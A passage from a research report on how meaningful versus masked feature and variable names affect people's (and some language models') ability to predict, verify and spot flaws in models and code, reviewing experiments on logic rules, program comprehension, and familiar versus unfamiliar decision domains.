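The researcher also has to be careful about how to make a model flawed. Changing the loan model's −3 to +3 raises the number of approvals from three of the eight possible applicants to seven, so someone who answered "approve" every time would be right seven times out of eight. Swapping the names of two features avoids this. If income now subtracts 3 points and a missed payment adds 2, the model is just as absurd, but it still approves three of the eight. The masked version doesn't change, so readers who see it can't tell the sound model from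 the flawed one. Their verdicts provide a baseline for how often people reject a model without relevant knowledge.

For error detection, the researcher needs two numbers from each condition. The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed models that people reject. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound models that they wrongly reject. Someone who rejected everything would catch every flaw but would not have detected anything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI work, warns that scoring hits alone "rewards suspicion". It combines the two rates using signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

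d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is zero when people reject sound and flawed models equally often. The criterion, c, is lower for people who are more inclined to reject models.

For example, suppose that people who see feature names reject 80% of the flawed models and 40% of the sound ones, while people who see masked features reject 60% and 20%. (Masked readers could detect some flaws if the flaws left a visible trace, such as an oddly high number of approvals.) In this case, names make people more suspicious but no better at telling flawed models from sound ones. d′ is about 1.1 in both conditions, and only c differs, at −0.29 with names and +0.29 with masks. Someone who compared only the hit rates, 80% and 60%, would wrongly conclude that names had helped a great deal.

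With only four flawed models in each condition, many people will catch all or none of them, and Φ⁻¹ is infinite at 0 and 1. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of models, so four out of four becomes 4.5/5, or 0.9. Four verdicts are still too few to estimate one person's sensitivity reliably, so the researcher should analyse everyone's verdicts together.

Some studies of AI advice define hit and false-alarm rates by acceptance rather than rejection. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, but only when the person first disagreed with the AI. A high false-alarm rate there is a sign of too much trust, whereas in a naming experiment that counts rejections it is a sign of too much suspicion.

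### Analysing the answers

The simplest analysis subtracts each person's error rate with names from their error rate with masks and tests whether the average difference is zero. This analysis, which the sample-size formula assumes, ignores differences between the models. Pollatsek and Well (1995), in *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research*, warn that leaving the rotation out of the analysis makes an experiment less likely to detect a real effect.

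Mixed-effects logistic regression uses every yes-or-no answer and takes account of who gave it and which model it was about. For simulation accuracy, the equation could be

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁(named) + β₂(flawed) + β₃(named × flawed) + β₄(second half) + β₅(named × second half) + person + model

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. They rise from 0.85 to 1.39 when accuracy goes from 70% to 80%. Each word in brackets equals 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The benefit of names in the first half is β₁ for sound models and β₁ + β₃ for flawed ones. β₅ measures how much the benefit changes in the second half, where unequal carryover would appear. Adding half of β₅ to the first-half benefit gives the average benefit over the session.

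The person and model terms account for differences in people's ability and in models' difficulty, and keep the analysis from treating 80 answers by one person as answers from 80 people. The researcher should also let the effect of names differ from person to person. Leaving out the model term would be a mistake. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) estimated how much people's ability and item difficulty varied in a house-price task, and found that item difficulty varied more.

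The same method works for verdicts, with "reject" as the answer instead of "correct". The coefficient of named × flawed shows whether names make people better at telling flawed models from sound ones, and the coefficient of named shows whether names make people more likely to reject sound models.

### Which part of a name helps

Comparing names with symbols measures the total effect of the names, but it doesn't show which property of the names caused it. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, separated several properties, although they tested language models, not people. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rows from 20 scientific datasets. After seeing a few complete examples, the models had to predict a missing number, such as the strength of a structure. Sometimes the columns had their correct names, and sometimes the prompt was anonymised,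 with no feature names and only a generic label for the number to predict.

The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With five examples, correct names raised the median R² from about 0 to 0.35. They then changed the names or the values to find out why.

| Condition | What it keeps | Gain in R² over anonymised |
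|---|---|---|
| Correct names | meaning, right feature, plausible values | 0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | meaning and right feature | 0.234 |
| Shuffled names | right subject, but wrong features | 0.046 |
| Cross-domain names | real words from another subject | −0.063 |

Shuffled names, which reveal only what the data are about, helped very little. Real words did not help by themselves either, as the test with names from another domain showed. Most of the benefit came from having the right name on the right feature, and about a third of it depended on the values being a plausible size. The benefit also shrank with more examples, falling to 0.04 with 100.

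Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when names and evidence conflict. They took 25 textbook formulas with two inputs, such as the depth and width of a beam, and made the inputs equal in every example, so that only the names showed which was which. Swapping the names generally reversed the predicted relation. In 12 of these tasks, they then replaced the examples with ones that contradicted the names. They scored the predictions from +1 (following the original formula) to −1 (following the swapped one). When all five examples contradicted the names, the score was −0.86 without names and −0.24 with them, so the language models moved towards the evidence in both cases, but less when they saw the names. The names' influence ranged from almost none for DeepSeek-V3.2 to very large for Gemini 3 Flash.

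People might respond differently from the language models. Words are easier to remember than symbols, so even cross-domain names could help people, and in some of Sniezek's experiments contradictory labels worked better than abstract ones. The task also differed from simulation, because the language models predicted facts about the world, not another model's output. But the same conditions would be useful in an experiment with people. Shuffling the names applies the swapped-name flaw to every feature, and cross-domain names would show how much of any benefit comes from words being easy to read and remember.

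In Ma and colleagues' formula tasks, a language model made every prediction in a separate session, so it could answer the same question with original, swapped and neutral names and carry nothing over. Experiments with people can't prevent carryover this way, so researchers have to choose between the rotation described above and separate groups. An experiment on family-tree rules, for example, used separate groups to compare names.

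## Experiments on rules and programs with meaningful or arbitrary names

The family-tree experiment comes from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning in which computers learn rules that people can read. In 1988, Donald Michie proposed a standard that such systems should teach people what they have learned, so that people do better than they would by studying the same data alone. To test this, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, defined a rule's comprehensibility as the mean accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly, which is the group's average simulation accuracy.

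### A family tree without family words

Muggleton and colleagues call a symbol public if everyone in the group already knows what it stands for, and private if not. The table shows their rule for grandparents in both forms. The sign ":-" means "if", and the comma between two relations means "and".

| Public names | Private names |
|---|---|
| `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y)` | `p(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)` |
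| `p(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)` | `p(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y)` |
| `p(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y)` | `p(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q2(Z,Y)` |
| `p(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y)` | `p(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q1(Z,Y)` |

The first line means that X is p to Y if X is the father of some person Z and Z is the father of Y. Both groups saw the output named p, and neither version contained the word "grandparent", so the experiment varied only the names of the inputs.

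Students also saw a tree diagram and a list of facts, such as father(jake, alice). In the private version, where the researchers also replaced people's names with pairs of letters, this fact became q1(ab, ac). Students answered seven questions about each rule, five on whether the relation held for a particular pair and two on who could fill a gap. In the public version, for example, p(john, sam) is true because John is Harry's father and Harry is Sam's. In the private version, p(ae, ap) is true because q1 connects ae to aj and aj to ap. Anyone who has realised that p means "grandparent" can answer the public question from the tree alone.

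The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken at least one course in Prolog, the language the rules were written in. They all worked through four problems in the same order: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. Each student saw only public names or only private ones. In two of the four problems, each student also got a helper predicate, an extra relation that makes a rule shorter. The helper p1 covers both mothers and fathers, so the grandparent rule becomes "X is p1 to Z, and Z is p1 to Y", plus two lines to define p1.

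The group with public names had higher mean scores on all four problems, but the difference was significant only for grandfather (b = 1.55 correct answers out of seven, p = 0.03). For great-grandparent it was marginal (b = 1.12, p = 0.069). The grandfather difference would not be significant after the usual correction for testing four problems. It also depended on whether the rule had a helper (b = −2.52, p = 0.017), so names may have helped with only one version of the rule. The higher means on all four problems are some evidence that public names help, but weaker evidence than four separate experiments would give, because the same students did all four problems.

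The nonsignificant results elsewhere are weak evidence that names don't matter. With two groups of 39, the experiment had only about a 42% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations on any one problem. Students also averaged between 5.7 and 6.2 out of 7 on the first three problems, which left little room for names to help.

Private names like "ae" and "aj" are easy to mix up as well as meaningless, so some of the difference may come from the notation rather than the loss of meaning. However, most students with private names still described the rules in family terms, so they had partly worked out what the names stood for. This may be why the only significant effect was on the first problem, but the problems came in a fixed order, so the effect of practice can't be separated from the difficulty of each rule.

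Every rule also agreed with what people already know about families. In the formula from the section on reasoning, p was close to 1, the most favourable case for names. Nobody saw a flawed rule, such as one that counted aunts as grandparents, so the experiment could not have revealed much harm from names.

### Students who worked out what the rule meant

The researchers also asked students to give p a meaningful name. Those who got it right scored higher on every problem.

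| Problem | Correct name | Incorrect name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

The gap was widest for ancestor, at 5.75 against 3.08. This rule refers to itself, since an ancestor is a parent or the parent of an ancestor. Many students mistook it for something vaguer, such as "related".

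The table doesn't show that finding the name made the rule easier to apply. A student who is good at logic would probably do well at both tasks, and working through the questions could also help a student find the name. The table also combines both groups, and the words "mother" and "father" may have made it easier both to name the rule and to answer the questions.

Varying the order of the tasks gave a better test. Some students had to name the rule before answering the questions, and others afterwards. If thinking of a name caused understanding, the first group should have done better, but naming first had no general benefit. However, students told to think of a name may not think of a correct one, so the right name could still help.

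Some people seem to find names useful. In a pilot with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, about a third made notes on their question sheets. Some of these notes showed that students had, unprompted, made up names for the rules before answering. Thirteen of the 16 answered everything correctly, and most found the correct names whether the inputs were public or private. Skilled readers may therefore have less need for names because they can supply their own.

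In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues presented the masked grandparent rule as chemistry, with q1 and q2 as reactions between substances. A program called Metagol had learned the rule from examples. The researchers asked 22 students to find the rule themselves. Thirteen tried, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the questions, and 5.24 after they saw Metagol's rule. People can therefore apply a learned rule fairly well with masked inputs if they can read the rule. The experiment had no version with named inputs, so it doesn't measure what names would have added.

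### Names for the steps of a calculation

The helper p1 had no meaningful name in either version of the family rules. Its close equivalent in programs is the intermediate variable, which stores part of a calculation for later use. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021) tested whether giving these variables meaningful names helps. They wrote three versions of six mathematical functions (short programs that each do one job). The first version did the main calculation in a single long expression. The second split it into steps, using variables with meaningless names such as "tmp1" and "tmp2". The third used the same steps but gave the variables meaningful names, such as "mean" in a function that calculates variance.

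The 113 participants, most of them with at least three years' work experience, saw one randomly chosen version of each function. They had to suggest a name for the function itself, which appeared only as "foo". The table gives the share of correct answers.

| What the function does | Long expression | Meaningful steps | Where meaningless steps fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts numbers | 94.7% | 93.9% | little difference |
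| Checks for a prime number | 85.7% | 86.8% | little difference |
| Calculates variance | 64.7% | 67.7% | little difference |
| Sums an arithmetic series | 52.8% | 57.2% | below both |
| Checks for parallel lines | 61.1% | 73.8% | below both |
| Checks for a right-angled triangle | 31.0% | 72.8% | between the two |

The cleanest test of names compares intermediate steps with meaningless names to the same steps with meaningful names, because nothing else changes. That difference was significant only for the parallel lines function. The large gain for the triangle function, the only single-function result to survive correction for multiple tests, came from the combination of splitting up the expression and giving the steps meaningful names. Splitting without good names seemed to hurt comprehension of two functions. Cates and colleagues conclude that intermediate variables are worth using only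 if they have good names.

Names appeared to matter most where the code was hard to understand. This fits the idea that people rely on meaning when reading gets difficult, although the hardest function also had the most room for improvement. The task may also overstate how much names improve simulation accuracy, meaning how well people predict a function's output. A variable called "mean" strongly suggests that the function calculates variance, but a reader who recognizes this could still get the arithmetic wrong when working out the output.

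### Names that mislead

Bad variable names can make code harder to understand than arbitrary letters do. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson (2017) asked nine professional developers to explain six pieces of real Java code. Each developer saw some pieces with their original variable names and others with letters (a, b, c and so on). Different developers saw the two versions of any one piece.

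The original names made three of the six pieces of code significantly faster to understand. For code that reverses part of a list, developers took 2.5 to 8 minutes with the names and 7 to 19 minutes when they started with letters in their place. One developer overlooked a "−1" in the code until the name "endIndexExclusive" drew attention to it. For another of the six pieces, names made no significant difference.

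The names caused trouble in the remaining two pieces of code. One replaces individual characters in a text and has inputs called "searchChars" and "replaceChars". Two of the four developers who saw these names thought it replaced one whole phrase with another and never corrected themselves. Everyone who started with letters got it right. The other piece shortens a text by cutting out its middle. It contains a number named "targetSting", a misspelling of "target string", although a string in programming is a piece of text. One developer with the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another answered wrongly, while everyone who started with letters succeeded in about the same time.

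*How Developers Choose Names* slightly overstates the result of this experiment when it cites it as evidence that misleading names are worse than meaningless letters. Developers who started with letters saw the real names later in the session, in two stages, and could change their answers. They understood the character-replacing code after seeing only the first set of real names. It may have helped them to read the code before the names could give them a wrong idea. The groups were also tiny. But the researchers had not picked these examples for their bad names, and were surprised to find such names in popular, professionally written software.

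### Predicting what a program will do

In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science students short programs and asked for the exact output for a given input. Of the code experiments, this one has the measure closest to simulation accuracy. Some programs kept their original variable names, some had uninformative names such as "var_bc5a", and some had real but misleading names taken from other programs. Others had a scrambled structure, which is a separate matter. The table shows how often students gave the correct output.

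| Variable names | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% (29 of 67) | 38% (24 of 64) |
| Uninformative | 21% (10 of 47) | 53% (31 of 59) |
| Misleading | 26% (16 of 61) | 50% (30 of 60) |

Masking names halved accuracy in one programming language and raised it in the other. Accuracy across both languages was 40% with original names, 39% with uninformative ones and 38% with misleading ones, so the averages don't show the difference between the languages.

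Nguyen and colleagues suggest that students were tempted to guess from the Python names and had to trace the code step by step without them. In one program, students who saw the original names got the words in the output right but missed that the program returned them as a list, while students who saw masks did better. In the earlier formula, the masks would have lowered w, the share of answers that come from belief.

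The results may also differ between the two languages because each had its own set of ten programs and different software produced the masks. According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), masks can be distracting if they are long non-words. A simple test that treats every answer as independent gives p ≈ 0.015 for the loss in JavaScript and p ≈ 0.09 for the gain in Python. Both p-values are too low, because the answers come from few students and even fewer programs. The evidence is stronger for the loss in JavaScript than for the gain in Python, but neither is well established.

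Correct answers tended to be faster than wrong ones in most conditions, but with misleading names they were slower in both languages. This fits the idea that people sometimes guess from names, since checking a misleading name takes longer than trusting it. Another possible explanation is that careful students are both slower and more accurate.

As in the rotation described in the previous section, each student saw programs with several kinds of names but never saw the same program twice. However, Nguyen and colleagues compared total scores for each condition rather than each student's scores with and without names, so the experiment doesn't estimate the effect within subjects.

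### Finding faults in code

*Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2017) compared three kinds of variable names within subjects: letters, abbreviations and whole words. The 72 professional developers who looked for defects in the code took longer to understand it when the names were shorter. The study is a direct precedent for testing the same people with and without meaningful names, but it used ordinary programs rather than a machine-learning model.

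The benefit of descriptive names also depends on the kind of fault. Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, found that 88 Java developers located a fault in a program's logic about 14% faster when the names were descriptive. The advantage disappeared for syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which a reader can spot without knowing what the code is for. Verification in Narayanan and colleagues' sense is similar, since it requires only what is on the page. Descriptive names helped experienced developers but not less experienced ones, perhaps because a name is only useful to someone who knows what usually goes with it.

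Meaningful names don't help with every task. *Meaningful Identifier Names* (2017) reports experiments in which different variable names did not significantly affect how well people could modify the same functions.

### How far code resembles a learned model

Reading a program is most like reading a small, fully visible model, such as the bank's points table, because the reader can work out any output by following the rule. The code experiments are therefore good evidence that names can affect people even when people don't need the names to get the right answer.

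Code experiments may overstate how much feature names help people predict a model, because names in code can reveal the rule itself. A programmer chooses "endIndexExclusive" to explain what a variable does in the program. A feature name like "missed payment" describes something in the world, and the model may use that feature in a way nobody intended, so the name mostly gives people expectations about the rule.

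These experiments may also understate the influence of prior beliefs. Cates and colleagues chose basic mathematics, and Avidan and Feitelson chose general-purpose tools, to avoid depending on knowledge of a particular field. People are more likely to have strong opinions about who deserves a loan than about how a program should reverse a list. The cue-label experiments are a better guide to the effects of such opinions. Programmers are also trained to follow rules literally, unlike most loan applicants.

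### Names written by language models

When an inductive logic programming system invents a helper predicate while learning rules, it usually gives it a placeholder name such as "inv1". Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, tried to generate meaningful names automatically. They wrote sets of rules about families, arithmetic and other subjects, hid some or all of the names, and asked seven language models to suggest replacements. Each model made three attempts and selected one. Four language models then scored the suggested names, giving 1 for a correct and precise name, 0.5 for a correct but overly general one, and 0 for a wrong one. Fourteen people scored most of the same names on the same scale.

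The best models named every hidden family relation correctly, while some small ones named none. All of these models are now well behind the best available. Both the language models and the people who judged the names made mistakes. For a relation that meant "is a divisor of", the language models preferred the reverse, a name that meant "is divisible by". The people got this right, but eight of the 14 gave full or half marks to the wrong name "ancestor" for one of the family relations. Plausible wrong names also misled the developers in Avidan and Feitelson's experiment.

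Names are difficult to score, partly because there is rarely one right name for something. In *How Developers Choose Names*, the median chance that two developers would pick the same name for the same thing was 6.9%, although most developers understood a name once somebody had chosen it.

The method failed on a real set of rules about which chemicals cause mutations. The set had 24 relations to name, and Gentili and colleagues found it hard even to tell whether the suggested names were meaningful, so they left that judgment to experts in the field. The method worked better on a short program, produced by a learning system, that described which places one can reach by road. Several models sensibly renamed the helper relation that the system had invented as some form of "directly connected".

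The 14 people in this study judged whether a name fitted, but they did not use the rules to predict outputs with either "inv1" or the new name, so the study did not test whether the names improve comprehension. Approval from language-model judges can't replace such a test. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a later study that borrows Michie's term, language models explained learned logic programs, and other language models scored the explanations. The researchers then compared people who learned from these explanations with people who learned alone or from experts' explanations. They concluded in their subtitle that the generated explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching people the strategy.

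## Experiments on AI decisions in familiar and unfamiliar domains

Most users of an AI system never see the rule behind its decisions. They see its earlier decisions, sometimes with a short explanation, and have to guess what it will do next. Celar and Byrne tested how well people could predict the decisions of their drink-driving app and its chemical-safety version.

### Two apps with the same cases

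The table shows how Celar and Byrne renamed all five features of the driving app, SafeLimit, to make the chemical one, ChemSafe.

| SafeLimit | ChemSafe |
|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | Occupational exposure limit (ppm) |
| Units of alcohol | pH |
| Duration of drinking (minutes) | Exposure duration (minutes) |
| Gender (male or female) | Air pollution rating (e-01 or e-00) |
| Stomach (empty or full) | PNEC rating (EC10 or EC50) |

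Both apps followed the Widmark formula, which estimates the alcohol in a person's blood. A level of 0.08% or more counted as over the limit, or as unsafe in the chemical version. Celar and Byrne chose only cases between 0.06% and 0.09%, half over the limit and half under, so the answers were rarely obvious.

Participants first saw 16 cases with the app's decision and a one-sentence explanation that mentioned a single feature, and rated how helpful each explanation was. Some participants got causal explanations, such as that Zoe was under the limit because she drank few units. Others got counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision, such as that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Participants then saw 16 new cases without decisions or explanations, predicted what the app would decide, and said how confident they were.

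Each person used only one of the apps, so the comparison is between subjects. In the first experiment, 177 people predicted the app's decisions. In the second, 173 others imagined that the cases described their own situation and decided whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. Two further experiments repeated these tasks with 184 and 186 new participants and an AI that was always wrong. Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and every explanation, so this AI might find Elliot under the limit because he drank on an empty stomach. (Celar and Byrne give a total of 731 participants in their abstract, but the groups in the paper add up to 720. Celar (2023), in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, reports the same four experiments under different numbers, so the thesis is not a replication.)

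### Agreement, helpfulness and confidence

The table shows how often people's answers matched the AI's decisions. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Driving app | Chemical app |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, predictions | 66% | 56% |
| AI right, own decisions | 63% | 57% |
| AI reversed, predictions | 42% | 52% |
| AI reversed, own decisions | 43% | 53% |

All four differences between the apps are statistically significant. For predictions, agreement is the same as simulation accuracy, so familiar features cut the error rate from 44% to 34% when the AI was right and raised it from 48% to 58% when the AI was reversed. For people's own decisions, low agreement with a reversed AI is good, because someone who refuses to drive when the app wrongly says they are under the limit has made the right choice.

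People gave nearly the same answers about the reversed driving app whether they were predicting its decisions or making their own, with 42% and 43% agreement. The first group should have learned from the 16 earlier cases that the app reversed every decision. Celar and Byrne suggest that people assumed the AI was trying to reach a correct decision and could do so, and therefore predicted whatever they thought was correct.

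The helpfulness ratings also depended on whether the AI was right. When it was, people found the explanations modestly more helpful in the driving version than in the chemical one. Familiarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment and 4% in the second, setting aside the effect of the type of explanation. With the reversed AI, people found the driving explanations less helpful than the chemical ones, and familiarity accounted for 34% and 40% of the variation. Participants who read about alcohol had evidently noticed that something was wrong, but nobody asked them whether the AI was mistaken, so the ratings are only indirect evidence that they detected the error.

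People's confidence did not match their accuracy. They were more confident with the driving app in all four experiments, including the two in which they agreed with the AI less than half the time. Those who predicted the reversed driving app's decisions were wrong more often than those who predicted the reversed chemical app's, but they were more confident in their answers. Celar and Byrne think that people were reporting confidence in their own knowledge of alcohol, not in their understanding of the app. An experiment that measured understanding by confidence would therefore have found that familiar features always help.

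The type of explanation mattered less. Counterfactual explanations improved people's own decisions when the AI was right, mainly in cases with a good outcome, but made no significant difference to predictions. The effect of familiarity on agreement did not depend significantly on the type of explanation in any experiment.

In the experiments on people's own decisions, Celar and Byrne also excluded participants with strong beliefs, for example that nobody should drive after even one drink. This removed 49 people when the AI was right and 59 when it was reversed. Celar and Byrne wanted to avoid participants who would give the same answer to every case, but these may also have been the people least likely to let the app change their minds.

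### Separating belief from learning

Averaging the results for the right and the reversed AI roughly separates what people already believed from what they learned about the app. This calculation is original to this report, not one of Celar and Byrne's results, and it combines experiments that had different participants.

Suppose somebody believes that drinking on an empty stomach puts people over the limit. This belief leads to agreement with an AI that is right and to disagreement with one that reverses every decision. Across the two, the effects of belief should cancel out. Anything the person learned from the app's earlier decisions should raise agreement with either AI. If L is the effect of learning and B the effect of belief, both in percentage points, then

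agreement when the AI is right = 50 + L + B

agreement when the AI is reversed = 50 + L − B

The average of the two is 50 + L, and half the difference between them is B. For predictions about the driving app, the average is (66 + 42)/2 = 54, so L is 4, and B is (66 − 42)/2 = 12.

| | Average agreement | Learning (L) | Belief (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, driving app | 54% | 4 | 12 |
| Predictions, chemical app | 54% | 4 | 2 |
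| Own decisions, driving app | 53% | 3 | 10 |
| Own decisions, chemical app | 55% | 5 | 2 |

Familiar features moved people's predictions much closer to their prior knowledge but, on this calculation, did not improve what people learned about the AI. In the formula (1 − w)r + wp, familiar features seem to have raised w, the share of answers that come from belief, which helped when p was high and hurt when p was low. For own decisions, people may have learned slightly less from the familiar app.

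The test statistics that Celar and Byrne report imply a margin of error of about 2.5 points in either direction on the difference between the two 54% averages. That is large compared with a learning effect of only 4 points, so familiar features could have increased or reduced learning by more than half without the experiments detecting it. The 2-point difference for participants' own decisions is also within its margin of error.

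The two groups of participants also differed in age. Those who predicted the right AI were 24.9 years old on average, and those who predicted the reversed AI were 39.1. If older people know more about alcohol or trust apps less, the effect of belief would not cancel out exactly. The two experiments on participants' own decisions are better matched, with average ages of 36.2 and 39.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes people learn equally well from a sensible AI and an absurd one, which may be false, especially if they can tell the two apart. Suppose people gained 8 points from the right driving app and nothing from the reversed one, because they dismissed it as broken. With B at 8, this would give 66% and 42%, exactly as observed. People would then have learned twice as much from the working driving app as from the chemical app because its features were familiar, but averaging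 the two driving apps would have hidden this difference.

Better learning could also fail to show up in the average. People who answer many questions from what they already believed have fewer answers in which to use what they learned about the app. If their average is still as high as everyone else's, they may have understood the app a little better on the questions where they did use what they learned.

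Participants learned little, averaging 54% after 16 explained examples, only 4 points better than guessing. The cases were so close to the limit that even someone who understood how each feature counted would have had trouble. Each explanation also covered only one feature and gave little idea of how to weigh it against the others. Meaningful names might improve learning more with a model that people can learn.

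### What a further group could have shown

Celar and Byrne had no group that answered the 16 test cases without having seen the app, which would have measured the effect of prior knowledge directly. They also had no group that saw decisions without explanations. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) gives figures from an earlier experiment by Warren and others that taught people about blood alcohol and included a control group. People were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% in the control group. Explanations added at most about five points in this familiar domain. The control group also went through a training phase, so its score does not measure prior knowledge alone. The experiment had no unfamiliar version for comparison.

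The kind of feature can affect accuracy too. *Features of Explainability* (2022), which also compared counterfactual, causal and no explanations, found that people were more accurate about features with a few categories than about numerical ones. The paper suggests this may be because numbers take more varied values. Celar and Byrne sensibly kept the number of categories the same in both apps, but "EC10" and "EC50" look more like quantities than "empty" and "full" do.

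The feature names may also have misled people in the chemical version. Someone who drinks eight units over five hours ends up with less alcohol in their blood than someone who drinks them in one, because the body has had more time to break it down. If Celar and Byrne applied exactly the same rule to chemicals, longer exposure made a chemical safer, the opposite of what most people would guess. (In an example in the paper's introduction, longer exposure makes a chemical unsafe, so I can't be sure what participants saw.) Part of the driving app's ten-point advantage could then come from bad guesses about chemicals rather than good knowledge of alcohol. The small positive B for the chemical app suggests that wrong guesses did not outweigh right ones, but they may have offset some of them.

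Besides changing the topic and the question, Celar and Byrne used a fixed formula instead of a model trained on data. This makes little difference to the task, since participants saw only cases and decisions, but it has more effect on how widely the result applies. Trained models often use features in ways that are neither sensible nor completely backwards. If participants' beliefs were right about four features and wrong about the fifth, the results would not show such a clear pattern.

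### The same people in familiar and novel domains

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have tested the same people on a machine-learning model with both named and masked inputs. The closest experiments also change things other than the names.

One of them comes from Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020), in *How causal information affects decisions*. They wanted to know whether the causal diagrams that some machine-learning methods produce would help people make everyday choices. In their fourth experiment, 586 people answered two familiar questions, about retirement savings and the risk of diabetes, and then three about invented systems. In one of these, two robots made music when they saw colours they liked. In another, aliens planted thoughts in each other's minds. Participants got the relevant causes and effects as a diagram or as text. (For the familiar questions, some got neither.)

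| | Errors on familiar questions | Errors on invented systems |
|---|---|---|
| With a diagram | 34.8% | 19.0% |
| With text | 42.5% | 20.8% |

The same people made about twice as many errors on familiar subjects as on invented ones. This seems to contradict Celar and Byrne's results for a correct AI, but the questions were not equally hard. The robot diagram practically contained the answer, while the retirement savings question required people to work out which of four financial decisions would reduce "volatility" and increase diversity. The familiar questions always came first, so practice could have helped only with the invented systems.

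Zheng and colleagues have better evidence that beliefs interfere, because they also tested familiar questions without any causal information. In their first experiment, 1,718 people advised a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. Without extra information, 11.2% chose a wrong answer. The error rate was 17.3% with an accurate explanatory text and 19.9% with an accurate diagram. In the second experiment, which was about managing diabetes, causal information improved the answers of people with no experience of the disease and worsened the answers of those who had some. In the fourth, it raised errors on the retirement question from 29.7% to 42.0%.

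Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, tried to find out why. They asked 337 people four questions about health and money, and for each question randomly showed each person a diagram, a text or nothing extra. The error rate was again lowest without extra information, at 38.4%, compared with 46.5% for text and 49.9% for diagrams. Participants also wrote down their reasons. Many considered things that the diagrams left out, such as side effects or how hard a change would be, and they did not always agree about them. One person thought a healthy diet was the hardest thing to keep up, while another called it one of the easier options.

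People did best when they relied entirely on the information or entirely on their own knowledge. Those whose beliefs partly matched the text tended to do worse. This suggests that models may be hardest to predict when they are close to what people expect, because people then have to decide which of their beliefs still apply. Masking the inputs would remove that difficulty, along with any help from correct beliefs. However, participants in these experiments had to choose the best action, and it is sensible to consider side effects when giving advice. Someone who considers them when predicting a model's output has misunderstood the question.

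Other experiments let familiarity vary from item to item and ask people to rate it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people judged claims with help from an AI system, and 58% of the time they were unfamiliar with the claim. They reported relying more on their own knowledge when they had some, but they agreed with the AI about equally often either way. As in the calculation above, equal agreement overall could hide opposite effects for right and wrong advice. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) had people rate whether they knew the answer to a problem immediately, might solve it with more time or could not solve it. Those who knew the answer judged the AI's solution most accurately when it came without an explanation, while those who could not solve the problem did better with one. Adelman's finding about feedback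 was similar, in that explanations add most where people know least. But neither experiment assigned familiarity, so the problems people recognised may have been easier.

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, used trained models in a familiar and an unfamiliar domain. They had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 predict which trees grew in an area of forest. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. Each person made 32 predictions, saw the model's prediction each time, with or without an explanation, and could then change their answer. A related journal article, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, reports that in the unfamiliar domain many types of explanation failed to improve people's understanding, their sense of the model's uncertainty or their ability to judge when to trust it. In the familiar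 domain, showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction worked better. This would make sense if people need to know what a feature means to learn much from its contribution. The difference could also come from the datasets, which had different features and models.

### Named and masked inputs given to language models

In the closest matches in the recent literature, the readers are language models. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to build interpretable models from small samples of eight datasets, once with the original names and once with codes such as "a01". Both versions used the same training examples, and the codes also replaced the names of categories and outcomes. Hiding the names raised the resulting models' error rate by 1.1 percentage points on average, but the effect varied a great deal between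 datasets. Errors in predicting which telephone customers would leave rose from 22.2% to 24.9%, while errors on a dataset about college fell from 19.0% to 16.8%. The experiment did not test whether names help anyone understand a finished model.

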